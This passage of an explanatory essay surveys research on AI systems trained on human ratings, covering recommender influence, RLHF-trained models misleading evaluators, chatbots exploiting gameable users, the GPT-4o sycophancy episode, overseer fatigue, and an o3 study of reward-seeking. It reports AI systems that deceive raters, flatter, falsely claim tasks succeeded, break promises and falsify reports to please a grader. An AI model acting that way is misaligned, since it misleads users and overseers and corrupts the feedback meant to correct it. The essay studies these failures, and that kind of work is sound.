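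Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the first point. They consider a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible outlooks, and the system can move them from the first to the second but not back. Let $\bar r_1$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step that some policy achieves after the change, and $\bar r_0$ the best average without it. If $\bar r_1 > \bar r_0$, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the higher average eventually makes up for any reward lost in bringing about the change.

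Clickbait is an example of the opposite effect. A misleading headline gets a click today but disillusions the user with the recommendations, so they click less later. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait because it doesn't count those lost clicks. A system with a longer horizon avoids clickbait even if nothing protects the user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

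A designer therefore can't pick a horizon that prevents every harmful strategy. Lengthening it to eliminate clickbait could introduce other strategies, such as building a habit over weeks until the user is addicted. Carroll and colleagues present the addiction example as a hypothetical and say researchers still don't know whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a recommender system optimizes. Suppose a video site predicts, for each video, how long the user's whole visit will last if the site shows that video next. It always shows the video with the longest predicted visit, records what happens, and retrains the predictor on the new records. The system chooses only one video at a time, but the length of a visit depends on everything the site shows afterwards, so each round of training builds the site's later choices into the predictions.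 Carroll and colleagues show that, with sufficiently accurate predictions, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole visit. In practice, prediction errors and changing audiences may weaken the effect. A designer who wants to know how far ahead the system optimizes therefore has to check what it predicts, as well as how many steps it plans.

### Preferences, beliefs and wanted influence

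A cognitive state in a DR-MDP includes preferences, beliefs, moods and appetite. Carroll and colleagues group these together because current methods for learning what people want can't separate them. They don't think every change in a cognitive state should count as a change in what the person wants. Someone who is too full for a second breakfast hasn't changed their tastes, and someone who drops an airline after learning about its baggage fee may want exactly what they wanted before.

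If a recommender system protects only people's preferences, it can still gain by misleading them about which posts or products satisfy those preferences. If it protects beliefs by holding them at a baseline, it gains nothing by informing anyone. For example, a news recommender that valued every article by what its readers believed last month would gain little by showing them news. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring actions by how the person would rate them with correct beliefs, so that deception couldn't raise the score. But somebody would then have to know which beliefs are correct, and Lang and Forré's proposal to model evaluators' beliefs addresses only part of that difficulty.

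Teaching is easier in this respect, at least in subjects with known answers, because the designer can test what the pupil has learned instead of relying on clicks or ratings. The designer of a Spanish tutor can use an exam, and can reward the tutor for changing the pupil's beliefs about grammar while protecting, say, the pupil's political opinions. A frozen click model would work poorly here. It would predict that a beginner has no interest in the tenth lesson, because a beginner wouldn't understand it, so the system would assign no value to the first lesson as preparation.

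Therapy has no such exam, because part of its purpose is to change how a person evaluates their own life. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants and optimises for it over many conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A chatbot that serves his later preferences has an incentive to steer him towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

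Another example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that no general formula can settle such cases. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's two outlooks the same ratings as Bob's, and the trainer's actions have the same effects on her as the conspiracy theories have on him. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. But any objective that depends only on the ratings and how they change must treat the two alike. The designer has to add something else, such as a judgement that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't.

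A designer who doesn't want to make that judgement could leave it to the person. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests that philosophers have proposed for nudges. Under Paul and Sunstein's test, the person must judge afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of having been manipulated, as Bob does after being influenced, and would require approval both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to every outlook the person might reach. Pettigrew's test allows teaching Spanish to a pupil who signs up for it and is later glad to speak it. It rules out converting Bob, but also nudging Diana.

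The test also doesn't help when a person has asked in advance to be protected from their own later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, she objects. If it had spent the intervening months soothing her worries about her health, she would be content, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

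Alice's first instruction expressed a preference about how her preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues note that a DR-MDP can represent such meta-preferences only indirectly. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that assistants respect them. Such an assistant could ask Alice at the start which of her instructions should still apply if she changes her mind. It would still need a rule for what to do if she later wants to change that answer.

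## Language models trained on people's ratings

Alice and Bob are invented, but developers train many chatbots on real people's ratings. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a language model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. In the cases below, the ratings rose because the model misled the people who gave them, exploited their weaknesses or wore down their attention, not because anyone forged a rating or rewrote a reward program.

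### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers independently. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

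The researchers trained the models with an automatic reward in place of human verdicts. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on visitors' general preferences at Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

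The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
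| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, it invented statistics that the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

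RLHF therefore made the evaluators' beliefs about the work less accurate. They wanted correct answers throughout, and their effort didn't drop. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Protecting the feedback channel wouldn't have helped, because the evaluators' verdicts weren't used in training. The model had learned to score well with an imitation of a hurried person, and the same tricks worked on real hurried people. Each output was also a single step, and MONA doesn't address manipulation within a step. Decoupled approval doesn't cover self-aggrandizing actions, such as persuasive arguments.

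When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less often. But a developer who can score every answer for correctness doesn't need the evaluators.

Detecting the problem from inside the model was no easier. The researchers tried a method that checks a network's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

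### Users who are easy to please

A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will rate its answer, but it can learn a lot about a user during a conversation. Many chatbots also let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training models on such ratings.

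They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided how each user would rate the conversation. Training then made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What pleases the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
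|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | encourage the desire |
| Booking | not hearing that the booking tool has failed | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | having tried something harmful, such as smoking | leave out the risks |
| Politics | agreement | agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

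Having every therapy user reward bad advice is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave sensible ratings, but a few were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model saw short background descriptions that hinted at which users were gameable. Even when only 2% were, it learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions didn't have to say that those users were gullible, because other differences were enough for the model to tell them apart.

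In the booking setting, the model influenced the user's beliefs, since the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. In the advice setting, it changed what the user did, and therefore the experience the user later rated. But in the therapy and politics settings, it didn't have to change the users, because they already liked validation and the model learned to supply it. Using their standards from the start of the conversation as a fixed baseline would have made no difference there, because those standards already rewarded bad advice.

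Securing the ratings wouldn't have helped in any of the four settings. Short-sighted training wouldn't have helped much either, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but this training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

They tested two other remedies. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. As in the invented example of the four ways to earn approval,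 when one trick was blocked, the next one earned the most approval.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's.

The study's weak point is its simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour. They also admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to find a small group of exploitable people if one exists, but not how large that group is among real users.

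### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users complained, and the company withdrew it.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, including to the model's memory, and thought that each change might have contributed to the problem. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

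OpenAI also used ratings to decide whether to launch the new version. Before the launch, it gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the good user ratings persuaded the company to go ahead. The check therefore had the same bias as the training. If people like flattery when they read it, a flattering model will do well in both.

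The update probably exploited tastes that users already had, although a chatbot that validates doubts and anger may also change what people believe. The feedback channel worked, so a more secure one would have delivered the same thumbs-ups. Unlike the simulation, the episode involved real users and a real product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

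OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users come to see through, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon can also give a system an incentive to change its users.

### How people rate conversations that mislead them

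Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, supplied what the simulation lacked, which was evidence about how real users rate potentially harmful conversations. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which an assistant might leave a person less in charge of their own life:

- *Reality distortion* affects beliefs. For example, the assistant confirms a user's suspicion that strangers are following them.
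- *Value judgement distortion* affects how a person applies their standards. For example, a user lets the assistant decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* affects what a person does. For example, the assistant writes a break-up message and the user sends it unchanged.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. The most common severe potential was for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

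The assistant seldom invented the false belief. Typically, a user asked the assistant to confirm something, it did so emphatically, and the user then made a larger claim based on the answer.

The researchers examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the transcript showed signs that the harm had actually happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, but those whose judgements or actions had gone against their own values gave a far lower share. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example by complaining that a message they had sent didn't sound like them, while those who had adopted a false belief mostly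 went on believing it.

People can lower a rating only for harm they have noticed, which complicates the earlier warning against late ratings. A user who rates a break-up message before sending it can't take the consequences into account, so a late rating is better for some cases of action distortion. Waiting may not help with a false belief, which may have grown stronger by then.

These are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who come to a chatbot for validation might simply be generous raters. Experiments give some support for a causal effect on people themselves, not only on their ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair their personal conflicts.

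The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness passes on users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, collected up to 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering, so the reward model scored such answers neither much higher nor reliably lower than others.

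Training on raw thumbs-up data may therefore encourage flattery more than training with a reward model that also reflects other aims. That would fit OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, in which the primary reward signal lost influence when user ratings were added. A tamper-proof record of Claude users' ratings would still have had this problem, because people who had come to believe something false sincerely approved of the conversation that helped them believe it.

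### Overseers who stop checking

People also rate AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this work wears down the people who do it. An overseer who has approved dozens of routine requests stops reading them closely. Over longer periods, people who rely on automation also lose practice in the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

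An overseer's fatigue could feed back into training, even if no developer intends it. When a tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, training treats the approval as a success. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The overseer then checks even less, and the next round of approvals is worse.

Here the overseer's attention declines. They may know what a good plan looks like and would spot the flaw if they read the page, whereas people in Wen and colleagues' experiment looked harder and still missed the errors. The evidence is also weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of fatigue and overreliance on automation, but they call the complete loop a potential one and present an argument, not an experiment.

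Methods that protect the feedback signal can do more about tiredness than about persuasion. Suppose an alert overseer approves 90% of careful plans and 50% of flawed but fluent ones, while a tired overseer approves everything. These numbers are invented. If the overseer is tired for a fraction $f$ of the time, careful plans lead by

$$(0.9 + 0.1f) - (0.5 + 0.5f) = 0.4(1 - f).$$

The lead shrinks as $f$ grows, but it never turns negative.

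Ordinary training can teach an agent to prefer flawed plans to careful ones. An agent might send fifty trivial requests first and then submit a flawed plan, which the exhausted overseer is certain to approve. A careful plan shown to an alert overseer is approved only 90% of the time, so training over the whole sequence would reinforce both the flawed plan and the fifty requests. Short-sighted training gives the agent no credit for tiring the overseer out. Decoupled approval would credit the tired overseer's approval to the plan the agent had asked about, so in this example training would still favor careful plans. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in general, because tiredness raises approval of flawed plans more than approval of careful ones.

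Even so, neither method makes the overseer less tired. If the overseer is tired 80% of the time, the lead is only 8 percentage points, and a modest bonus for finishing quickly could outweigh it.

To protect the overseer, Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, which tests attention without relying on the approvals themselves. A developer could go further and exclude from the training data any approvals from a session in which the overseer missed a planted error.

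### Whether trained models aim at reward

Much of the work on tampering describes agents that try to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, is among those who object that trained models need not do this. In Turner's view, reward shapes a model during training by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds might come to care about diamonds. If it learns only later that a training process exists, its values may already produce the rewarded behaviour, leaving little for training to change.

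Turner therefore thinks designers should ask which rewards will instil good values and when to give them, and expects RLHF to work if developers do it skilfully. If this is right, elaborate schemes to keep an agent from seizing its reward would address the wrong problem.

Demski, who divided wireheading into an easy and a hard problem, agrees that training an agent by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward, but argues in reply that training can't penalise a model that does. As with the labelled bridges, a model that tracks whatever produces the rewards will fit the feedback at least as well as an equally capable model with the intended goal.

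They also disagree about whether the order of the training data matters. Demski suspects, with low confidence, that it matters little, because a large network contains all the competing possibilities from the start. Turner answers that this argument is too broad, since an agent that acquired good values and then stopped learning would obviously keep them. Demski grants that the order may matter more in some kinds of training than in others.

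Demski also describes a developer who trains an agent on examples of tampering with its own circuits, punishing it each time. If the developer hasn't first specified what the agent should aim for, they could easily overlook that the agent can still manipulate the human.

Turner may be right about models' goals, but that would change little in the cases above. Wen and colleagues' model didn't need to have approval as a goal, because training strengthened whatever produced approved answers, including persuasive wrong ones. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers, but if it does, the model had learned to manipulate people without aiming at their ratings. An incentive in the training setup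 is a reason to expect training to reinforce a behaviour, whatever the model's goals.

The model's goals matter more when circumstances change. If a model learns that its grader has different preferences, its behaviour should change if its goal is the grader's approval, but not if its goal is to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

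Simply telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may recognise the test. The researchers instead trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some coding habit, such as double quotation marks, and another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. A second copy's documents had the preferences reversed. If the first copy shows the habit at a rate $p$ and the second at a rate $q$, the measure is

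$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using two opposed parties matters because a model that knew only the grader's taste might follow it for users' sake, assuming they shared it.

On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The measure changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties.

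The researchers then replaced coding habits with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, it was the other way round. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
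|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

This does not refute Turner's claim that models need not aim at reward, because that claim is about what is possible. But in this run, more training made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Turner also hopes that models will acquire values before they learn about the training process. That order may be hard to arrange for language models, which can read about training and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

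The result is less direct evidence about the manipulation of human judges. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scored code. The model changed its own behaviour to suit the grader's preferences, and the experiment didn't test whether it would try to change those preferences or give the grader a false picture of its work. The late version did deceive a human supervisor to satisfy the grader, but the supervisor wasn't the one grading it.

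The finding would carry over to human raters only if a model treated them as it treated the program and misleading them were a good way to win approval. Wen and colleagues provide evidence for the second condition, but in different and much smaller models. Højmark and colleagues also caution that they studied one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and that the invented documents might have changed the models in unintended ways.

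The 9% in the table is somewhat encouraging. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. A model like this might behave well for any judge who can recognise honesty, but a human judge with only three minutes to check an answer may reward the appearance of honesty instead.
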